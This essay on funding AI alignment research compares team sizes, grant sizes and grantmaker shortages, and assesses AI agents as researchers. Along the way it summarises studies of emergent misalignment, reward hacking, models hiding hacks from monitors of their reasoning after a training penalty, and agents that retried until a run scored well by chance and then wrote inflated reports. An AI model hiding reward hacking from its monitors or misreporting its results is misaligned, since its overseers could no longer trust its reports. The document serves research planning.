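Theorists mostly need salaries, time to think and colleagues who can find mistakes in their proofs. They can usually work without frontier models, special security or a team of engineers, and a group of four can coordinate by talking to one another. Their compute costs little unless they hand much of the research to AI agents.

Six researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory, published a good example in May 2026. Researchers usually estimate a neural network's average behaviour by running it on many random inputs, but this works badly for rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, testing it on a million random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of triggering that behaviour.

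In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated the average from the network's parameters instead. They started with a description of the inputs as a whole and worked out approximately how each layer changes it. For simple networks of a fixed depth, they proved that their best method can reach high accuracy with less computation than sampling, and that the ratio between the two grows in proportion to the network's width (the number of units in each layer). In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

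These networks had about 330,000 randomly set parameters, whereas a frontier model has many billions of trained ones. The method also works less well on deep networks. Six people were enough to show that the idea works in a simple case, but making it work on a frontier model might take many more, if it is possible at all.

### Experiments on open-weight models

Anyone can run open-weight models and train them further because their developers publish the parameters. A researcher can rent enough compute to experiment on a model with a few billion parameters, and free software takes care of much of the engineering. One person can run a whole study, so it may not require any coordination. Security is usually simple too, though a team that trains a model on dangerous material has to keep the resulting model private.

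The best-known discovery by a small team in this area is emergent misalignment. In early 2025 Jan Betley and seven colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the existing model further, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money. OpenAI had not released the model's weights, but it let customers fine-tune the model for a fee.

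According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The model seemed to learn something about the intentions behind the code as well as the code itself.

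Other groups soon produced the effect in open-weight models by training them on bad medical advice and other data. Researchers at Anthropic also found it in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own products, so it isn't limited to artificial experiments. A small team discovered the effect, but only a company could easily check whether it occurs in that kind of training.

Small teams have continued to contribute to research on emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), a team of six at ETH Zürich, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 questions and tasks. Most earlier studies had used about fifty questions or fewer. The team reports that two models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. They trained each model only once on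 each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also say the cause of emergent misalignment is still disputed, almost two years after the phenomenon was discovered.

Another team of six, some of them at Anthropic, found that harmless data can make harmful data more dangerous (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, *Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). They worked mainly with an eight-billion-parameter model. Their harmful examples showed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task properly. Each example came with an instruction asking for this behaviour. Developers use such instructions in the hope that the model won't misbehave when nobody asks it to.

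After training on the harmful examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time when given the same special instruction, roughly the same as before training. When harmless examples with an ordinary instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the harmless examples let the model associate the bad behaviour with the special instruction rather than the task. A company that tests each training dataset separately could therefore miss a danger that appears only when it combines them. The whole training set contained just 970 examples.

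It is uncertain how well such findings carry over to larger models. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and a security course on a model with 14 billion parameters. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course material, the reverse of the pattern Betley's team saw in GPT-4o. A result from a small model can likewise change in the next frontier model, so someone with access to larger models needs to check it.

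### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted model normally don't have, so they work on open-weight models or inside a company. Security becomes expensive only when the model is secret. Compute and engineering needs depend on the question. One person with a modest amount of compute may be able to study a few behaviours in one model, while a tool that monitors every answer from a popular model has to be fast and reliable, which takes more engineering.

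Nadaf, who has no institutional affiliation, worked alone on why emergent misalignment happens. Nadaf ran the same answers through an ordinary model twice, once after text describing the speaker as reckless and once after text describing the speaker as cautious. Comparing the model's internal activity in the two cases yielded a small set of directions that seemed to represent the speaker's character. Much of this set was the same across four unrelated subject areas, and it was present before any harmful training.

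Nadaf then blocked those directions while fine-tuning the model on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking randomly chosen directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, with no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the directions cause misalignment in that one model. Blocking them isn't yet a practical remedy, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

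A much larger team worked on detection. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes for it, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the probes can detect reward hacking in real time and on a large scale. The paper has 18 authors, six of them core contributors.

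The number of authors is a rough measure of effort, since some may have contributed for a week and others for a year. But it makes sense that building something developers could use every day involved 18 authors, while explaining an effect in one model involved one. A funder could support the explanation with a small grant and see whether it holds up before paying for the engineering.

### Scalable oversight

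A theorist needs little more than pen and paper to design a method for supervising powerful AI systems. Later, someone has to train large models with the method and recruit people to judge the results. That work needs substantial compute, engineers who can run long training experiments, and close coordination among the engineers, theorists and human judges. It also needs strict security if the models are not public.

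Debate works only if at least one of the two AI systems is truthful. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that does not require this. It uses the fact that whoever controls the computer can save a model's state and return to it later. Four researchers, from MIT, the Technion, the company Succinct and RESI, wrote the paper.

Suppose a model makes thousands of small judgments about a company's records to decide whether the company broke the law. A person can check any one judgment but doesn't have time to check them all. Suppose also that the final answer can be wrong only if more than 10% of the judgments are wrong. If the answer is wrong, checking 44 judgments at random will uncover an error about 99% of the time, however many judgments there are.

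A dishonest model might still give inconsistent answers to suit different questions. To prevent this, the checker asks one question, returns the model to its saved state and asks the next, so that earlier questions can't influence the answer. The full method also checks that the model combined its judgments correctly.

Guan and colleagues tested the method using a simple program that recognises handwritten digits in place of the human judge. The checker consulted this program about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times if it had repeated the whole calculation. The guarantee fails if the model can store information for later use somewhere the checker does not reset. It is also unclear how many real decisions are robust in the required sense, and finding out would take experiments with language models and people.

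Resolution wants to employ theorists and experimenters together partly for this reason. Its founders point out that their theories will describe simplified versions of AI systems, so even a correct proof will leave doubts that experiments could reduce. They also expect proofs to help them choose which experiments to run. This is a reasonable argument for a larger team in the later stages, but Guan and colleagues did the earlier work without a larger team.

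### Evaluations of frontier models

The cost of evaluating a frontier model depends mainly on what its developer will let the tester see. Anyone can pay to test a released model, and a small team can afford a narrow test. Realistic tests of AI agents need more engineering, because testers have to build convincing simulated workplaces and read long records of what the agents did. To test a model before release, a team also needs the developer's permission, good security and enough staff to meet the developer's timetable.

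Companies let outsiders test their models for some purposes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. These tests mainly cover what people could do with the model, but outside testers who study alignment need similar arrangements.

Tests of finished models often show that behaviour has changed but not why. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training could explain this, or the models may have learned to recognise tests. To find out which, testers would like to compare versions of the same model from different stages of training.

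In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about pleasing whatever grades its work. They took versions of a model that had undergone different amounts of this training and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader liked and what users or the law preferred. They then measured which preferences each version tried to satisfy. Apollo, which had about forty staff, depended on OpenAI for the intermediate versions of the model.

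vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test as a project for a training course. vigji could do so because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, had published versions from before and after the reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3. This does not refute the original result, because the two models had different training, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect is universal. One person working alone could make this check because someone else had designed the test and published the model.

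### Changes to how frontier models are trained

Changing how a frontier model is trained requires money for training runs, engineers who can alter complicated software, and security to protect the model from theft. The people responsible for data, training, testing and release also have to agree on the change. Cheaper kinds of research can do without these things, and at present only the companies that train frontier models have all of them.

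Company staff can also see mistakes that outsiders would never hear about. Developers read models' written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. In October 2026, Google disclosed a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

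Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of actual hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change.

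This was a small training run and not part of any product. An outside team could afford to test a similar penalty on an open-weight model, and Thinking Machines Lab would like to support research on how models learn to evade this kind of monitoring. Outsiders, even Resolution with its $160 million, could not have noticed the accident because they do not see Google's training records. The case therefore supports doing some research inside companies, or with their cooperation, but it is not evidence for large independent organisations.

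OpenAI argues that companies should do much of their safety work while building and releasing models. Resolution's founders agree that people with close access to frontier models are best placed to solve some problems. They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them models, security and a view of training. They chose independence partly because they may find only obstacles to alignment, and in that case, they write, "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

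### How small teams can share the fixed costs

A small team does not always have to pay a large fixed cost itself. Suppose a kind of research has a fixed cost of $5 million and b is 0.5. A funder with $15 million could give it all to one team, or it could spend $5 million on a shared facility that reduces each team's fixed cost to $500,000 and give ten teams $1 million each. According to the formula, the ten teams would produce more than twice as much as the single team. The numbers are again invented, and the gain disappears if the ten teams are less than half as productive as the one, or if they all need the whole facility at the same time.

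Compute is the easiest resource to share. Thinking Machines Lab's credits suit many of the questions that arose from Betley's discovery. The company asks, for example, whether ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally cause broad misalignment, and whether early signs can warn of serious reward hacking. Clarke and colleagues' work with 970 examples shows how much a modest amount of fine-tuning can do. Credits like these would cover little of the cost of training a large model from scratch.

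Other funders provide both compute and a place to work. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer researchers office space, computing equipment and grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000. The institute strongly prefers people who will work there in person. The latest call for proposals also covers nanotechnology and brain research, so only some of the money will go to alignment. Applicants waited about three months after the October deadline for a decision, which is a long time for a team that needs compute to follow up a surprising result.

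Universities and governments run large computing clusters that many research groups can use. Sharing works well for experiments that can wait in a queue, but less well for a team that needs thousands of chips without interruption for two months. A funder that expects several such requests may have to choose among the teams, no matter how large the cluster is.

Shared software saves each team from solving the same engineering problems. SAELens and Neuronpedia do this for interpretability. Domingues and colleagues have published a standard test for emergent misalignment, so another lab can compare its models with theirs without writing thousands of questions. vigji's replication includes its code, data and modified models. But a team with a new kind of experiment may need its own engineer.

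Hosted access lets small teams experiment on models they could not train themselves. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from Betley's experiment and had it write lists of numbers. They removed 666 and other numbers with bad associations, but another model trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned. The researchers needed to fine-tune a capable model, but they did not need access to its parameters.

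A company that hosts a model can forbid experiments on it, hide its internal activity or withdraw it before anyone has replicated a result. Open-weight models avoid these problems, but they may lack the abilities or behaviour a researcher wants to study. Access to either kind of model doesn't give outsiders the records of how a company trained its latest model.

Partnerships can fill some of this gap. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI for "embedded" evaluations, which bring its testers closer to the company's own work. In December 2026 it published a method for measuring which reinforcement learning pressures make a model's traits more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has seven authors, drawn from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, so a small team can include people from two competing companies without anyone changing jobs.

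A partnership lasts only as long as the company wants it to. An outside team that depends on one may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company, or may need its permission. Apollo's paper attributes its broader opinions to the Apollo authors alone, which gives both sides some protection. A funder can help by paying for the outside team's work, so that the team doesn't need the company's money as well as its models.

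### Suitable teams and grants

The table gives rough recommendations based on these examples. In entries marked "evidence", a team of about that size has produced a useful result. Entries marked "judgment" are estimates. The evidence comes from only one or a few cases, so it shows that a team of that size can do the work, not that the size is the best one. All the grant sizes are judgments. They assume $200,000 per person per year, the middle of the range in Marius Hobbhahn's 2023 proposal for new teams, and exclude large compute bills. They would be considerably higher at Resolution's salaries.

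| Type of work | Team size | Basis for team size | Grant for one year (judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory, including the theory of scalable oversight | 4–6 | Evidence: results by teams of four and six | $0.8–1.2 million |
| Experiments on open-weight models | 1–6 | Evidence: results by one person and by teams of six | $0.2–1.2 million |
| Interpretability: explaining one effect in an open-weight model | 1–4 | Evidence for one person, judgment for more | $0.2–0.8 million |
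| Interpretability: tools for everyday monitoring | 10–20 | Evidence: a result with 18 authors | $2–4 million |
| Scalable oversight: tests with large models and human judges | 10–30 | Judgment | $2–6 million |
| Evaluations of released frontier models | 3–10 | Judgment | $0.6–2 million |
| Evaluations that need unreleased models or training records | 10–40, with a company's cooperation | Evidence for an organisation of about 40, judgment for fewer | $2–8 million |
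| Changes to how frontier models are trained | Company staff, with 2–6 outside partners | Judgment | $0.4–1.2 million for the partners |

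## Whether there are enough people to spend the money well

Every grant needs one person to investigate it and another to lead the work it funds, and both kinds of people are scarce. In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. Including programme heads, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise it to between 70 and 90.

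### How the shortage favours large grants

If 30 to 60 people give away $1 billion a year, that is $17 million to $33 million each. The table shows how much time they would have for each grant. It assumes that each person works 230 days a year and spends a third of that time on other duties, such as advising grantees. The third is Hazell's guess about his own time at Coefficient.

| Size of grant | Grants per grantmaker per year | Working days per grant |
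|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 170–330 | 0.45–0.9 |
| $1 million | 17–33 | 4.5–9 |
| $10 million | 2–3 | 45–90 |

Grantmakers also have to spend some of those days on applications they reject. At the Alignment Project's acceptance rate of one in thirteen, a grantmaker would have three to six hours per application if they made only $1 million grants, and 17 to 33 minutes if they made only $100,000 grants.

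When grantmakers run out of time before they run out of money, large grants can be the right choice even if small ones produce more research per dollar. Suppose a grantmaker has $30 million and time to investigate ten grants, all to equally good teams with a funding exponent of 0.5. Ten grants of $100,000 would leave $29 million unspent. Ten grants of $3 million would produce about 5.5 times as much research in total, but only 18% as much per dollar.

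Hiring a second grantmaker would be better still. The two could make 20 grants of $1.5 million, which would raise total output by another 41% if the extra ten teams were as good as the first ten. The funder would gain from the hire as long as the extra teams were more than about 40% as productive as the first ten. Even at $500,000 a year, the new grantmaker would cost less than 2% of the budget.

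### Evidence that good proposals go unfunded

Hazell saw promising proposals fail for lack of staff time, and Coefficient also had ideas for new projects that its staff never explored. Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to look for projects themselves. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient gave them the money to start an organisation, but Brewer thinks it would probably have lost them if it had been slower or had fewer grantmakers.

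Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably give out more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, he expects that money to go unspent for another year. A Coefficient recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, makes a similar claim about the whole field, in which dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years.

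All these people make grants or used to make them, and some were trying to recruit colleagues. Hazell's experience was in policy, and nobody has followed up the rejected proposals to see how good they were. But the growth in spending supports their account. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. By Hazell's rough count, its programme staff only doubled, or slightly more, in the three years to the end of 2025.

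### Hiring, regranting and larger grants

80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens of new grantmakers, but there are few places to train. Funders want people who know AI safety, judge character well and can be trusted with millions of dollars. Hazell says Coefficient easily attracts bright young applicants but struggles to find people with six or more years' experience who can manage others and plan a programme. He thinks it has probably also hired too slowly. Many of the people it wants could also lead research or start an organisation, so hiring them as grantmakers leaves fewer people for that work.

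Regranting partly avoids this problem because researchers can make grants without leaving their jobs. If 100 researchers each spent ten days a year on it, they would contribute as much time as six or seven full-time grantmakers. With $400,000 each, the top of Manifund's range in 2025, they could give away $40 million. That would pay for many first attempts, but it is only 4% of $1 billion, so regranting cannot distribute most of that sum unless the budgets become much larger.

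Larger grants are the quickest remedy. Two of Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an established nonprofit whose work the funder already knew. A funder can rely on experience when it renews such a grant, but it wouldn't know any of 700 new applicants for $100,000 each. The danger is that money goes to the teams that are easiest to approve. Larger grants also leave hiring to the recipient, so they help only if the recipient can hire well.

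Funders can save time without making grants larger. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) proposes that funders stop asking every applicant to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and prove that they can run it. Instead, one group would do the first two jobs and publish the plans, and the grantmaker would only have to judge who could carry them out.

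The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already does something similar. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, and helps find someone to lead the project if the proposer doesn't want to. This could work well for a secure computing facility or a shared software library, but it would work less well for mathematical theory, because the person who had the idea for a proof is often best able to finish it.

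### Too few founders

One reader of Hazell's article guessed that about 1,000 people work full time on AI safety. If so, Coefficient's planned spending for 2026 alone would be $1 million per person, five times the middle of the range Marius Hobbhahn suggested for new teams in 2023. The difference can go to higher pay, compute or new people. Higher pay can attract researchers from AI companies, as Coefficient hopes, but if nonprofits only hire from one another, it raises their costs without adding anyone to the field.

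Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, believes the main shortage is of founders and of people who build training programmes. Applications to be a MATS mentor were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers in the field grew only 1.25-fold. At 1.25-fold a year, the field would be six times as large after eight years. Kidd wants it to grow between 10- and 100-fold in that time, which would take growth of 1.33- to 1.78-fold a year.

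Kidd blames the field's culture for part of the shortage. Researchers get more prestige, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers, so people who could start an organisation have reasons not to. AI safety attracts worried and sceptical people, who don't always enjoy launching companies. Some grantmakers held back young organisations because they thought rapid growth was risky.

Kidd is a founder, and so has an interest in raising founders' status, and admits that the argument is short of evidence. The growth figures are also consistent with employers turning applicants away because few are good enough, in which case more organisations would not create many more useful researchers. Kidd answers that funders and training programmes can keep their standards high while recruiting more widely. The figures on mentors are mildly encouraging, because offers to mentor were growing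 faster than requests for places. But MATS needs mentors who can teach people to choose good research questions, and we can't tell from a count of applications how many can.

Kidd asked funders to invite proposals for new organisations and give examples of what they wanted. Coefficient Giving has since done this with a call for founders, which its *Project Tailwind* describes as one response to a shortage of top talent. Coefficient pays a bounty for referring a successful founder, and also looks for founders through talent scouts, direct approaches and pitch days. It thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects. Recruiting them would add to the supply of independent leaders, though some would leave useful safety work behind.

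According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can get $200,000 to $2 million from Tailwind to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation, and then $20 million to $200 million or more to expand it. A team that makes good progress can apply for the second grant after three months, so staged funding need not mean a long wait between grants. But Timaeus started with $143,000, less than Tailwind's smallest grant, so the field still needs other funders for the earliest experiments.

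Coefficient also tells applicants that they may do better to start a new team inside an existing organisation, which might already have the expertise, relationships or scarce resources the project needs. A good researcher then wouldn't have to build a payroll system, and Coefficient could back a new leader without creating a new nonprofit, though the leader would give up some independence.

### Whether large teams train leaders or absorb them

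New teams need experienced researchers to found them, and large organisations want the same people. Suppose a research leader takes on three junior colleagues, and one of them is ready to lead after three years. If every leader does this, the number of leaders doubles every three years. If a large organisation hires six leaders and gives them only experienced colleagues, the field has six fewer new leaders after three years. Resolution's plan not to hire people who still need substantial mentoring therefore reduces the supply of new leaders, an effect that its own research results will not show.

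Large organisations can be good places to learn because they can give a beginner one manageable part of a project, and another mentor if the first is busy or leaves. In a team of four, the leader may have no time to teach. But a junior researcher in a small team may have to plan experiments and talk to funders much sooner, which is practice for leading such a team.

Leaders have come from both large and small organisations. Geoffrey Irving and several of Anthropic's founders came from large ones, while Jesse Hoogland learned to lead by founding Timaeus. These cases don't show which kind produces more leaders per dollar, because large organisations often hire people who were already likely to become leaders. Nobody seems to have counted how many junior alignment researchers at each kind of organisation later led a project.

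A funder could ask its larger grantees for that count. It could also pay them to take on junior researchers and to set aside time for senior staff to supervise them. For a grant like Resolution's, ten such places at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or about $10 million over five years, which is about 6% of the full $160 million.

### Small teams with many AI agents

Resolution hopes to make up for the shortage of people by using AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its founders expect most of their impact to come from automating research very successfully, which would take an enormous amount of computation. They want experienced researchers to direct agents much as a professor directs a laboratory. They also think theory will help them choose which automated research to pursue, because a proof can rule out many bad ideas before anyone runs an experiment.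 However, they are not confident that automation will work in time.

If it does work, a small team could use a very large grant well. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but his proof relied on a vast amount of mathematics that nobody had written in a form a computer could check.

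Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that dozens of agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days under one researcher. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the researcher's mathematical guidance consisted of occasional instructions about what to prove next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof and how each depended on the others.

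The agents produced about six billion output tokens, the pieces of text a model writes. They used an internal model with no public price, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for a newer model. At that rate the output would cost about $240,000, roughly a year's funding for one researcher at a nonprofit. Someone running such projects back to back could spend $8 million a year on output tokens alone.

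Anthropic later had 1,000 agents repeat the proof without a researcher guiding them. They took 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first attempt, though the task was easier because Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from that attempt. Still, few human teams could make use of 1,000 new members within a day. Agents can also work together on engineering projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used 16 agents and $20,000 of computation to write a 100,000-line program that translates other programs into machine instructions.

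Agents have also done useful work on alignment itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception and reward hacking. The agents proposed a method, trained a model with it, saw its scores on several public tests and tried again. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

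For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at $4 an hour and paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, about the same as six hours of a researcher's time, plus the hire of chips.

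The comparison favours the agents more than it appears to. They could learn from their failures, while the researchers had one attempt, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150, so luck probably raised it. But 150 cheap attempts are valuable to a funder even if agents are no better than people. People still had to choose the behaviours and find tests that measured them well. When the agents had only one test on which to improve their score, the results did not carry over to other tests.

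### Why judgment is harder to hand over

When agents write proofs or programs, or try to raise test scores, a computer can check whether they have succeeded. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks on which reasonable experts may disagree "fuzzy". In the Fermat project, people had to make sure that the final theorem was the right one, but they did not have to read the 13 million lines that proved it, because the proof checker would reject a false step however convincing it looked.

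Alignment researchers often face fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether good behaviour in tests means that a more capable model will behave well in use. No computer can check the answer, and people may not discover a mistake until after a company has released a dangerous model. Researchers also have to combine many pieces of evidence, which are worth less if they rest on the same assumption. AI agents that are copies of one model are likely to share assumptions.

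People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that agents' mistakes will be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make errors that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test under the file name "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Their paper is the main warning about Resolution's plan, and Irving, Resolution's head of research, is one of its four authors.

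Experiments on open-ended research support the warning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus chips for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help but drew weak conclusions from small or artificial datasets, and the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. When automated reviewers pointed out design flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design.

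The agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they knew how much was left. A funder could have given them ten times the budget and got the same papers. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the work and because they had their own views on how to answer the questions. But a separate run with another company's model had nearly all the same faults.

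Even a measurable goal doesn't guarantee success when the task requires a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and the other made no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored well by chance. They then wrote reports that made the results look better than they were, so anyone relying on those reports would have to check everything.

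### How many people an automated team needs

How far agents can reduce the need for people depends on how much of the work is judgment. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 95 are checkable work and 5 are judgment, and agents do the checkable part 100 times as fast. The project now takes about 6 days, so the same people can finish about 17 times as many projects. If 40 of the 100 days are judgment, the project still takes about 41 days, and they can finish only about 2.5 times as many. Even faster agents would hardly help then. The team would need more people with good judgment, or agents that have it.

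These limits may not last. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are already several versions old. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the testing organisation METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. METR's latest review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. For now, people at AI companies set research priorities and decide which results to follow up, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026).

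For a problem with a reliable check, such as proving a stated theorem or reducing a well-measured fault, a funder can reasonably give a few people several million dollars, most of it for computation. Three researchers at $200,000 each with $5 million of computation would need $5.6 million. Such a grant takes little of the grantmaker's time and occupies few of the field's researchers. The funder should release the computation in steps, after a small run has shown that the agents can make progress, because agents may waste a large budget or fail to use it.

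Where much of the work is judgment, the number of good researchers still limits how much money a team can use well. AI agents may let such a team manage with fewer programmers and junior experimenters, but they also produce far more results for its senior members to assess. If one person can properly assess five results a week and the agents produce fifty, the team needs ten such people to assess them all. Choosing people who disagree about the problem would be wise, since they are more likely to notice an assumption that all the agents share.

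Automation could make the shortage of leaders worse. Junior researchers have usually learned judgment by running experiments, and they will have less to learn from if their team gives all the experiments to agents. Bowkis and colleagues expect that, as automation advances, human researchers will act like a funding body, choosing directions and evaluating what the agents produce. The field would then need many more people with the skills that its 30 to 60 grantmakers have now.
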